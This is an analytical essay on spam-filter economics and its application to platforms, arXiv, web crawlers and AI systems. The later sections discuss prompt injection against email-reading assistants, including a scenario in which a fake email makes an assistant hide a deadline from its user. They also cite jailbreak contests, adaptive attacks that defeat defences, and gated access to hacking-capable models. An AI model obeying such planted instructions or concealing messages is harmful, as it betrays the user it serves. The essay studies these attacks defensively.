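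The other error is failing to recognise AI-written text, which would make 51 percent too low. Suppose the program flags 1 percent of the spam people wrote and 80 percent of the spam AI wrote. If it flags 51 percent of all spam, AI actually wrote about 63 percent. The program may also become less accurate as models change. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that detectors trained on one generation of models failed badly on abstracts written by another.

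Templates could push the estimate the other way. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested a detector, set to flag 1 percent of human writing, on web pages from before 2022. The actual rate was higher, and the errors clustered on particular websites, probably because their templates triggered the detector. Much spam uses templates too, so one popular new template could add thousands of false positives.

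Baker and Cartier reported a much sharper change in phishing emails that employees had flagged after filters missed them. In samples of these emails, 4 percent showed signs of AI in November 2025, 56 percent in December and 40 percent in January 2026. The signs included emojis, rounded buttons and neat labels in the hidden formatting code. People can produce all of these, and Hoxhunt gave no error rate. Criminals also buy ready-made phishing kits, so a single popular kit with tidy code might explain much of the jump.

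Phishing has not clearly increased as AI's share of it has grown. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* counted 3.8 million attacks in 2025 and 3.76 million in 2024, but APWG warned that its later counts may be too low because some mail systems now stop users from forwarding phishing messages to it.

### Does AI-written mail get past filters?

Older filters can struggle with phishing emails written or reworded by AI. Toth and colleagues cited earlier work in which Gmail, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint, a commercial filter, were worse at detecting phishing emails after a language model had reworded them. Teesside University tested filters on 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4. Gmail let 86 percent through and Outlook 96 percent, while Yahoo blocked 90 percent. But Yahoo also flagged between 58 and 66 percent of legitimate emails written by AI, so it may have been reacting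 to the style or the sender rather than the fraud.

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing to staff at a German university. The university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 messages. However, there was less for the filter to detect than in a real attack, because the links led to a harmless training page.

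A filter can use a language model too. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, classified 97.25 percent of 381 emails correctly and flagged no legitimate ones. A model like this can recognise a suspicious request even when it is written in perfect English. The sample was small, but much stronger models are now available.

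### Does it fool more people?

Good English alone seems to make little difference. Czybik and colleagues compared four kinds of email in their experiment, which covered 7,741 employees.

| Kind of phishing email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Same message for everyone, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Same message for everyone, written by AI | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
| Personalised by an expert | 24.2% |

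A program personalised each message by searching the web for the recipient's email address, summarising what it found and writing an email to match. Comparing the personalised emails with the generic ones somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because only people with public information online got personalised emails, while most of the generic ones went to people without any. In smaller control groups of people who did have public information, between 3.3 and 7.6 percent clicked on the generic emails.

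However, the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and the researchers used small models that run on an attacker's own computer. Stronger models may already do better. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, 54 percent of recipients clicked in fully automated emails, the same share as for emails written by human experts, although that experiment was far smaller.

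Other studies also suggest that personal details matter more than polish. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested messages like those a colleague's hijacked account might send inside a large organisation, and found that AI and human authors did about equally well overall. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared real phishing emails with ones that a model had written using the target's social media posts. Language models acting as judges rated between 75 and 92 percent of the AI emails as personalised, but only 8.6 percent of the real ones. The study attributed the difference mainly to the social media details.

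AI has therefore changed the time and money a spammer spends more than the text he sends. Each email from Czybik and colleagues' program cost about 3 cents, or 30 cents for each person who clicked. Their human expert spent seven minutes on each email, or nearly half an hour per click. Before AI, a fraudster had to choose between sending a crude message to thousands of people and a convincing one to a few. Now he can send thousands of convincing messages, each different enough to escape a filter that looks for copies.

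### What still gives a spammer away

A filter can judge even a perfectly written message by who sent it and what the sender wants. In the university experiment, the attackers wrote to many people under each invented name, and Czybik and colleagues noted that a filter could have caught the campaign by those names alone. An attacker could use a new name for every victim for free, but domains are more expensive. If a domain costs $10 and he uses a new one for each victim, his cost per click rises from 30 cents to about $100. If he uses each domain for 100 victims, the cost per click is only $1.30, but a filter can then use the domain's other messages to identify him.

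A filter can therefore still learn a lot from the age and record of the sender's domain, authentication, and whether the recipient has ever written to the sender. It can also follow the links, but 20.3 percent of the suspected AI-assisted emails in Hoxhunt's analysis used open redirects, which send the reader through a reputable website to hide the final destination. Another 4.9 percent gave a phone number to call, which Baker and Cartier say filters don't usually treat as suspicious.

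The request is the hardest part of a fraudulent email to disguise, because the fraud depends on it. A scammer can't steal a password by email without at some point getting the victim to type it or approve a login. But many legitimate emails also ask people to log in or pay a bill, so the request helps identify fraud mainly when combined with evidence about the sender.

### Messages stop, but people remain

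A filter acts on messages, accounts and domains, and a spammer who loses one of these can try again the next day. Filtering limits how many people spammers reach, which may be all that a recipient needs. It doesn't directly stop them in the sense of making them give up or putting them in prison, but it could put them out of business if their remaining mail no longer paid for itself.

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured how close spammers were to that point in *Spamalytics*, a 2008 study. They infiltrated a botnet (a network of infected computers) and changed the links in its spam to lead to copies of the spammers' websites. They followed almost 500 million messages from three campaigns, according to CircleID (2008).

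One campaign advertised a pharmacy. The researchers' copy of the site showed an error when customers tried to pay, so nobody lost money. The Next Web's *One sale for every 12.500.000 Spam messages sent* (2008) reported 28 attempted purchases from almost 350 million messages over 26 days.

Suppose the spammer earns a $40 commission on each sale. At one sale per 12.5 million messages, he earns $3.20 per million, so he profits only if sending a million messages costs less than that. If better filters halve the number that reach an inbox, he earns $1.60 per million sent. He can make up the lost sales by sending twice as many messages, but he profits only if his costs are below $1.60 per million. KDnuggets' *Study shows how spammers cash in* (2008) likewise suggests that spammers may be vulnerable to anything that makes sending more expensive.

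The study covered one botnet, and the figure comes from one product, so we can't infer from it what all spam earns. But the study shows that Graham was too optimistic in expecting falling response rates to destroy the business, since this botnet was still sending spam while making fewer than one sale per ten million messages.

### Cutting off the servers

A more direct approach is to attack the machines that send spam. In November 2008, two internet companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm whose customers ran the control servers for several large botnets. Spam worldwide fell almost immediately, by roughly half or more, but by about March 2009 it had returned to its previous level.

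The disconnection removed the control servers but left the botnet computers infected. Within weeks, the operators of at least one botnet set up servers elsewhere and regained control of their machines. For those few months, the shutdown reduced spam for everyone, including people whose providers had poor filters. But it cut off a whole hosting company, so any honest customers lost their connections too.

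Later operations prepared for the spammers' response. In 2011 Microsoft obtained court orders to seize the control servers of Rustock, one of the largest spam botnets, and took steps to keep its operators from using backup domains. Rustock didn't recover, though other botnets continued to send spam.

### Following the money

A spammer who sells goods also needs a way to take payment. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the part of the business that would be hardest to replace. According to Softpedia (2011), they collected about a billion spam messages over three months and kept some 300 million that advertised medicines, fake luxury goods or pirated software. They traced the domains and servers behind the advertised shops and made more than 100 purchases to find out which banks took the money.

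A handful of banks handled the payments for 95 percent of the products advertised in spam, and Dark Reading's *3 Banks Service Majority Of Spam-Driven Sales* reported that three banks served most of the trade. A spammer can register another domain in minutes but needs a bank's approval to accept cards, and few banks were willing to serve this business.

The researchers suggested that Visa and Mastercard could refuse to settle payments to the bank accounts of known spammers. Discover reported that card companies already restricted some online gambling payments, but that the proposal raised civil liberties concerns. A narrower rule would harm fewer honest people. Refusing payments to one shop's account would punish that shop for its conduct, while refusing all payments to its bank would also hurt the bank's other customers.

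Brand owners later used the narrower method of buying goods from the sites, identifying the bank from the payment and complaining to the card networks, which could press the bank to close the account. Some sellers went out of business, while others found new banks or screened their customers to keep out test buyers. Losing a bank hurt sellers more than losing a domain, but brand owners had to keep making purchases and complaints, just as filter operators have to keep updating their filters.

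This approach works best against spammers who sell things to people paying by card. It does little against fraudsters who steal passwords or persuade companies to pay false invoices by bank transfer, because they don't need a card company's approval. They only need an account that stays open until they have moved the money.

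## How does the model carry over to online platforms?

Like email, an online platform such as a video site or an advertising network lets strangers reach large audiences at little cost. In email, thousands of receivers judge the same sender separately, so someone whose mail Gmail filters may still reach people at Outlook. A platform has a single operator, which can judge conduct more easily because it sees everything a member does there. But its mistakes are more serious, because it can remove a member completely.

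The table shows what the main parts of the mail system become on a platform.

| Part of the mail system | Version on a platform | What is weaker or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Open entry | Anyone can open an account | One company can change the terms for everybody |
| Verifiable name | A checked identity document or business record | Most members give only an email address or phone number |
| Little trust at first | Limits on what new accounts can post or spend | A good record on one platform rarely counts on another |
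| Scoring by conduct | A history of complaints and removed posts | Many people who do harm behave well most of the time |
| Spam folder | Hidden comments or reduced reach | Users often can't see what the platform has hidden |
| Appeal | A request to the company that made the decision | No other provider can deliver to the same audience |

### Checking who advertisers are

Advertising is the part of a platform most like bulk email. Google says it blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025 and suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts. It also says mistaken suspensions fell by 80 percent, and it has a program that verifies advertisers' identities.

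Verification could plausibly reduce both missed fraud and mistaken blocking of honest advertisers. A swindler who has had to prove his identity can't easily return as a newcomer, as players could in Friedman and Resnick's game, where names were easy to replace. An honest locksmith whose ads resemble a fraudster's can show that his business is registered. Google also has two advantages over a mail receiver: advertisers pay it, and it can check an ad before anybody sees it.

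We can't tell how much of the reported fall in mistaken suspensions came from verification, because Google could also have reduced them by leaving more doubtful accounts open, which would let more fraudsters stay. A percentage fall also doesn't show how many mistakes remain. If 1 percent of the 2025 suspensions were mistaken, about 249,000 lawful advertisers lost their accounts. Like Gmail's catch rate, the 8.3 billion figure doesn't show how many bad ads got through or how many good ones Google blocked.

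Identity checks suit advertisers better than ordinary members. A company selling something rarely needs to hide its name from the platform, but a person posting about an abusive employer may have a good reason to.

### Letting members vouch for each other

Ostra, a system Mislove and colleagues proposed in 2008, uses the links between people who already know each other to limit unwanted messages. It does not check identities or read messages.

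Suppose Ann wants to write to Carl, a stranger, and both know Ben. Ostra finds the chain from Ann to Ben to Carl and reserves one credit on each link. If Carl wants the message, or doesn't respond within a few days, Ostra releases the credits. If he marks the message as unwanted, Ann owes Ben a credit and Ben owes Carl one, so Ben is no worse off overall. In the main tests, no one could owe more than three credits on any link. After three unwanted messages, Ann can't send anything more through Ben until her debt shrinks, which it does by 10 percent a day.

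Over time, the number of unwanted messages a person can send each day is at most:

d × L × D + S

Here d is the daily reduction in debt, L is the debt limit on each link, D is the number of links the person has, and S is the number of unwanted messages the person receives and reports each day. S counts because reporting unwanted messages earns credit. Someone with ten links who receives no unwanted messages can send 0.1 × 3 × 10, or three unwanted messages a day, after using up the initial credit. Opening a thousand false accounts doesn't raise this daily limit, because every message must leave through one of the attacker's links to a real person.

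Mislove and colleagues simulated Ostra on a map of 446,181 YouTube users. When about 1 percent of the users were attackers, an ordinary user received 0.22 unwanted messages a week. When recipients wrongly marked 30 percent of good messages as unwanted, Ostra still blocked only a few messages, because it could usually find another chain of acquaintances.

This works less well on a video-sharing site, because every upload has to reach the same destination. If the site's moderators wrongly rejected 64 percent of good uploads, members would be unable to send about 40 percent of their uploads. Mislove and colleagues thought such a high error rate very unlikely.

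In another simulation, which used 100 days of email from two research institutes, Ostra delayed fewer than 1.5 percent of messages. The average delay ranged from about 2 to 17 hours, depending on how quickly people judged their mail. The institutes' records had no labels for junk mail, so the researchers deleted 95 percent of incoming messages at random to imitate its removal.

The YouTube map was also a stand-in for a network of people who trust each other. Links on YouTube take almost no effort to make, and one user had more than 20,000 of them. By the formula, an attacker with that many links could send 6,000 unwanted messages a day. The researchers expected Ostra to work better on a real trust network, because people can maintain only about 150 to 200 relationships.

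However, Ostra gives up open entry. A newcomer can join only with an introduction from an existing member. Members with few links are also more likely to run out of credit by accident.

### A spam folder for abuse

A platform that finds an insulting post usually either leaves it up or removes it for everybody. Consumer Reports' *Digital Harassment*, written with the free-expression group PEN America, proposes a third option, based on an idea the journalist Sarah Jeong explored in 2015. A filter would move suspected abuse aimed at a user into a private dashboard, where the user could read it, ignore it, block the sender or ask a trusted friend to go through it. Other people could still see the post, so one filtered by mistake would lose only one reader.

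Some platforms already use part of the spam-filtering model. Instagram hides comments containing offensive words by default, and TikTok lets users hide comments from strangers. But most of the built-in filters can only be switched on or off. Users also can't easily see everything these filters have caught, whereas a spam folder is useful partly because users can check it.

Judging senders by their conduct is harder with abuse than with spam. An account that sends spam typically sends little else, but in a Reddit study cited by Consumer Reports, only 2.9 percent of the comments from abusive accounts were toxic. A filter that scored those accounts by their share of bad comments, as T-Online scored mail servers, would rate them about 97 percent harmless. The filter could count abusive comments instead, but a record of past conduct can't predict a first offense, and Laura Edelson, a computer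 scientist, told Consumer Reports that a sizeable group of people send only one harassing message in their lives.

The filter therefore depends more on the content, which is hard to interpret. A swear word may be a joke between friends or an attack by a stranger. Trolls have sent women journalists pictures of empty egg cartons to taunt them about their fertility, and a program that can't detect the reference would not flag the pictures. Filters can also be unfair to the people they should protect. Some have wrongly flagged African American English as hateful, and researchers at Google found that their models rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. A quarantine makes such mistakes less damaging but doesn't prevent them.

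The proposal's most important limit is that some abuse does harm even if its target never sees it. Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, pointed out that a scam email can't hurt someone who doesn't open it. But if a stranger publishes a woman's home address, hiding the post from her leaves her in danger and may delay her finding out. Consumer Reports therefore wants the dashboard to supplement a platform's own moderation. The dashboard works best for personal insults, while the platform still has to remove posts that help people harm someone.

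Platforms may also have less reason to filter abuse than mail providers have to filter spam. Spam costs a provider money, but an angry argument keeps people on a platform, where they see more ads. Some former platform employees disagree, saying that advertisers don't want their brands to appear next to abuse and push platforms to moderate.

### Who may post on arXiv

arXiv is a free online archive where scientists share papers, usually before other experts have formally reviewed them. It holds nearly 3 million manuscripts. Volunteer moderators check that each new paper is relevant and meets basic scholarly standards, but they don't review it as a journal would.

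Until January 2026, a first-time author could qualify to submit to arXiv with only an email address from a recognised university or research institute. This class rule took almost no effort to apply, but the address showed very little about the paper beyond where its author worked or studied.

Since 21 January, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). People who have already posted in the same section don't need one. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the change responds to a growing number of fraudulent submissions.

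An institutional address still helps in some fields, though it is no longer enough by itself. According to arXiv's guide *Math Endorsement*, mathematicians can get an automatic endorsement if they have such an address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted. Those who have claimed papers but have no institutional address don't qualify automatically, which can put independent researchers at a disadvantage.

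Endorsement and Ostra both use existing members to introduce newcomers. But Ostra limits a newcomer after every unwanted message, while endorsement mainly controls entry. Once endorsed, an author can keep submitting papers, and moderators have to examine each one.

arXiv has also restricted one type of paper. In late 2025 it stopped taking computer science reviews and opinion papers that had not already passed peer review. The Decoder explained that arXiv lacks the resources for thorough quality checks and so relies on outside reviewers. Such papers had never officially been an accepted type, although moderators used to let some through. This is a class rule, but authors can satisfy it by getting a paper reviewed elsewhere first.

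A rule arXiv announced in May 2026 targets conduct instead. Authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains clear proof that they didn't check text from a language model. Examples include references to papers that don't exist and leftover instructions from the model to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). This standard of proof protects careful authors but misses bad papers whose authors delete the obvious signs. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), research integrity experts welcomed the penalty but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

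### Two papers a month

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers per calendar month, with no more than three under consideration at once. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced the limit as a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Monthly submissions had almost doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's papers led to almost 9,000 support requests, or about 22 for every 100 papers.

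arXiv had previously limited people case by case. Boboris explained that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce separate papers, so moderators could restrict the few who were well above it. AI has made that signal much less useful. Somebody who submits eight papers in a month may be flooding the archive, or may be a good scientist with fast tools.

Submissions are also hard to screen by their content. arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it, so a program that recognised AI-written text would flag many acceptable papers. Moderators have to decide whether a paper contributes anything, and arXiv says it is getting more dense AI-written papers and more "thin papers of narrow scope". Judging such a paper takes an expert, while counting how many papers an author has submitted takes only seconds.

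Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, also defended the limit as fair. He told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up so much of the moderators' time that good papers can wait for days or weeks. His description also supports restricting only those authors. A mail provider in this position would start every sender at a low limit and raise it for those with good records.

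Suppose 36,000 people submit one paper each in a month and 500 people submit eight each, for a total of 40,000 papers. Of the 500, 400 send poor papers and 100 send good ones. A limit of two papers per person per month would stop 2,400 poor papers and 600 good ones. A limit that rose with an author's record could let the 600 good papers through, if moderators' past decisions reliably separated the two groups.

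That condition may be hard to meet. Moderators don't fully review papers, so an author could build a good record from thin papers that barely meet the standard. New authors would have no record, and authors given a lower limit than their colleagues would probably complain, adding to support requests. A uniform limit avoids these disputes and is quick to introduce, so it is easier to defend as a temporary measure than as a permanent one.

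For most authors, a false positive under this rule means waiting until the next month, which is much milder than losing an account. But a scientist who regularly produces three good papers a month will fall further behind each month. Avasthi (2026) objected that rejected papers count towards the limit and that volunteers' time now determines how much science arXiv can take in. Counting rejected papers stops people from submitting one weak paper after another until something gets through, but it also means that a paper rejected by mistake uses up half of its author's monthly allowance.

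Submissions rose again in the first month of the cap, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4 percent more than in September, compared with average growth of about 3 percent a month over the previous two years. One month of data isn't enough to tell what would have happened without the cap, especially since submissions vary with the academic calendar.

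There are two likely reasons why the total didn't fall. Most authors may never have submitted more than two papers a month, so the cap would hardly have affected them. In the invented example, it would cut the total by only 7.5 percent. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) also pointed out that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not all its authors, so large teams can take turns. An author with eight papers could submit two and have three co-authors submit two each.

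The total is also a poor measure of the cap's success, because arXiv introduced the cap to protect moderators' time. Better measures would be how many poor papers moderators had to read and how long good papers waited.

arXiv lets authors appeal when moderators decline a paper, but the outcome is final and comes without feedback. In some cases it asks for acceptance by a journal before it will consider the appeal. An author who loses can publish elsewhere, but not to the readers who check arXiv every day.

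### Crawlers and AI agents as new senders

Website operators face a similar choice about automated visitors. A crawler is a program that downloads pages in bulk, for example to build a search engine or train an AI model. An AI agent may visit just a few pages to answer a question or buy something for one person. Both can look like ordinary visitors, and large numbers of them can slow a site down.

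A site can use a robots.txt file to ask named crawlers to stay away, but obeying it is voluntary. A crawler normally gives its name in each request, but the name is as easy to forge as the From line of an email. Some sites therefore block nearly all automated visitors. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. Site owners can admit them, but a new crawler that obeys robots.txt is initially blocked along with those that ignore it.

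Web Bot Auth is a proposed system, similar to DKIM for email, in which a crawler's operator signs each web request so the website can check which domain is responsible for it. The website can then set rules for that operator, such as ten pages a minute and no access to paid articles, and withdraw access if the crawler breaks them. The IETF took up work on a standard in 2025, and OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests that year.

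Some research services already treat programs better if they identify themselves, though these services require much weaker proof. ecosyste.ms' *rate limiting the right way* (2025) describes a "polite pool" for users who supply an email address. These users get steadier service, and the operator can contact them about a problem before or after limiting their access. Everyone else can still use the common pool.

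Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers for scholarly works, uses the same arrangement. Crossref's *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* gives these limits:

| Type of request | Public pool | Polite pool |
|---|---|---|
| One record | 5 a second | 10 a second |
| A list of records | 1 a second | 3 a second |

Crossref set lower limits for lists because they put more load on its servers. It expected the new limits to affect only the few users who were making many complex requests from several IP addresses at once. A limit on each address would have done little to stop them, just as it would do little to stop spammers who spread their mail over many machines.

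arXiv also dealt with a flood of automated requests in 2026, and it responded more selectively than it did to the flood of papers. Maltzan (2026), in *Rate limit issue*, reported in June that its data service had been slow for several days and had been telling some users too soon that they had reached their limit. arXiv traced the problem to an increase in traffic and put limits on the new traffic that was contributing to it. Server logs show which requests are causing an overload, but arXiv has no such log of which papers are worthless.

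Signatures protect websites less fully than authentication protects email. Gmail can require every sender to authenticate, because all mail comes from a server with an owner. A website that required signatures from every visitor would turn away people who browse anonymously, so a dishonest crawler can leave out the signature and pretend to be a person. Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of this kind of disguise in August 2025. Perplexity disputed the findings and argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question is different from crawling.

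Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shops for users, complaining that it didn't identify itself. Perplexity replied that an agent acting on a customer's instructions should have the same access as the customer. Both positions have some merit. A shopper who sends an agent to buy one book has done nothing to justify a block, but the shop can't apply rules on conduct to the agent's operator without knowing who the operator is. If the agent gave its name and the shop judged it by its conduct, the shopper could still buy the book. But Amazon could also use the name to block every agent that competes with its own.

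## Does the model hold where a single miss is very costly?

A mail provider that lets through one spam message in a hundred still runs a usable service. The same miss rate could be disastrous for an AI assistant that can send its owner's files to strangers, or for a company selling an AI model capable of breaking into a hospital's network.

### How a low error rate adds up

Suppose each attack has a probability *m* of getting through. It fails with probability 1 − m, and if the attempts are independent, *n* of them all fail with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

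P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A filter that stops 99 percent of attacks will probably miss at least one in 100 attempts. If it missed only one in 1,000, an attacker could regain about the same chance of success by trying ten times as often.

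A missed advert hardly matters, because the harm from adverts grows with the number of misses. If a filter lets through one advert in 100, the recipient loses a second or two. But a thief who wants to copy a company's customer records needs to succeed only once.

Spam filters also have advantages that are missing when a single miss can do serious harm. They learn from millions of messages that people have labelled, whereas few examples exist of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Recipients report spam within hours, in time for the filter to catch the rest of the mailing, but a company may take months to discover that someone has stolen its files. The company also can't undo the theft, whereas a recipient can delete any spam that gets through.

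Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula is only a guide. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a test in which one strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6 percent with ten attempts and 63 percent with 100, while the formula would give 38 and 99 percent. The formula's figures were probably too high because some tasks were much easier to attack than others, so extra attempts on the hard ones kept failing. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker may learn from each failure.

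### Assistants that read strangers' messages

An AI assistant that reads email or web pages may mistake text written by a stranger for an instruction from its user. An attack that exploits this is called a prompt injection. In one test scenario, a user asks the assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

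*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the public contest that the scenario comes from. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5 percent, the formula gives an attacker a 39 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so the participants weren't running out of ideas.

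These rates are higher than a real attacker could expect, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. But most attacks also had to stay hidden from the user, who then couldn't report them the way people report spam. Contests can partly replace those reports by supplying labelled examples, and Dziemian and colleagues gave each AI company the attacks on its own models.

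Developers have to keep collecting such examples, because a defence can do well against old attacks and fail against new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences, one that marks which text the model should trust and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time. Attacks that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against each.

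Newer models resist prompt injection much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Even if the 129 scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent.

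The programmer Willison (2026) made the same point about another test, in which 6,000 attempts failed. He thought training had made these attacks much harder, but he advised against using an assistant where an injection could do irreversible damage. If the true success rate were 0.05 percent, 6,000 straight failures would happen about one time in 20, and an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 1,400 attempts.

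Buyers often lack the figures to make this calculation. VentureBeat compared what four AI companies had published by mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showed how the success rate rose with repeated attempts.

### Detect the attack, list the websites or limit the assistant?

A detection filter checks incoming text for hidden instructions, as a content filter checks mail for spam. It lets the assistant read anything, including a first message from a stranger, but it misses some of those instructions, and misses weigh heavily in the formula.

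An allow-list restricts the assistant to named websites. This keeps it from reading instructions on unlisted sites, but a listed site may contain text written by strangers. In the contest, participants hid instructions in places such as reviews, code comments and adverts. An allow-list also blocks honest websites that nobody has listed, such as a small shop's.

A list of places where the assistant is allowed to send data is often more useful, because an attacker who takes control of the assistant can't make it post customer records to an unknown server. The list has to be narrow, because if it includes a popular file-sharing service, the attacker can open an account there and have the assistant send the records to it.

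The third approach is to limit what the assistant can do. An assistant might draft emails but not send them, or need its owner's approval before it pays a bill. Suppose a detection filter misses 1 percent of attacks and the owner wrongly approves one hijacked payment in ten. Requiring approval then cuts the chance of losing money in 100 attempts from 63 to 9.5 percent. If the assistant has no access to the bank account, it can't make a payment however often the attacker tries.

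Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that an attack's chance of success depends heavily on the assistant's working environment. VentureBeat reported that an attack failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the attack had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6 percent of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. The two environments differ in more than the assistant's permissions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of limiting permissions alone.

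MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends restricting what AI agents can access, monitoring them and being able to shut them down. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, also told organisations to restrict agents' access to the open internet.

Limits make an assistant less useful and can't remove every danger. An owner who has to approve 100 actions a day will probably stop checking them carefully. Almost any email assistant also needs to be able to mark an email as read, which is the harmful action in the contest scenario.

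### Who may use a model that can hack?

The owner of an email assistant can take away its access to the bank, but a company selling a model that finds security flaws has a harder problem, because defenders need the same ability that criminals want. O'Shei (2026) writes in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that finding a flaw takes "the exact same reasoning" as writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. A filter that sees only the request may therefore be unable to tell whether it came from a software maintainer or a criminal.

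AI companies have responded in several ways.

| Measure | What it judges | Who mainly bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Membership of a selected group | Defenders outside the group |
| Fable 5's safeguards | The content of each request | Lawful users in security and biology |
| Verified access | Identity and purpose, then conduct | People who can't prove who they are |
| Account bans | Past conduct | Early victims, and users banned by mistake |
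| Exclusion by country or ownership | Class | Lawful users in the excluded group |
| Moonshot's changes to training | Nothing about the user | Every user, including defenders |

### Starting with selected defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to organisations on an allow-list called Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reported that the partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, which could use the model to scan their own code and open-source code (code that anyone may read and reuse).

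Anthropic argued that defenders needed a head start because other developers would soon have similar models, and some might not release them safely. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

The 10,000 flaws are good evidence that the partners used their access, but not that keeping everyone else out prevented attacks. The head start also helps only if somebody fixes the flaws before criminals find them, and a count of discoveries doesn't show how many have been fixed.

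### Judging each request

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the company kept for selected partners. Separate AI programs check requests to Fable 5 for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. If they flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

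In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks when nobody tried to evade the checks. Outsiders offered a reward for defeating the checks spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works on almost any request. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said it probably can't prevent such methods completely, and that it wants to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before they are widely used.

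At launch, the checks affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and Anthropic admitted that some of the flagged requests were harmless. If criminals are rare, nearly all of the flagged requests must be harmless. For example, if 100 sessions in a million are malicious and the checks flag 40,000, at least 99.75 percent of the flagged sessions are innocent. Suspending all those users would be indefensible, but giving them a weaker answer is a much smaller burden, similar to delaying a message in quarantine.

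That burden falls heavily on a few professions. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* tells people doing even routine security work to expect frequent switches, and advises against using Fable models for professional biology. For a virologist, the checks work much like a restriction on the whole profession, although they examine the request and not who sends it. They also examine files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger them.

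Anthropic has also revived the old idea of charging senders. It bills users for some blocked requests, including those flagged for biology, to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked before the model starts answering, and it says it bills for the categories with the lowest false positive rates.

All users of these models also give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps their traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. A criminal can ask for one harmless-looking piece of a program at a time, so checking each request separately may miss the attack.

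### Checking the person

OpenAI relies more on verifying identity. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026), it announced that it was extending its program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It wanted clear criteria and automated checks, and said it shouldn't "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compared the levels of access in May. The ordinary model refused to write an exploit for a published flaw. For verified users, the model wrote the exploit but wouldn't run it against a live website. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group after stronger checks, would do both. Verified users still had to follow rules on conduct, and safeguards still blocked actions such as stealing passwords.

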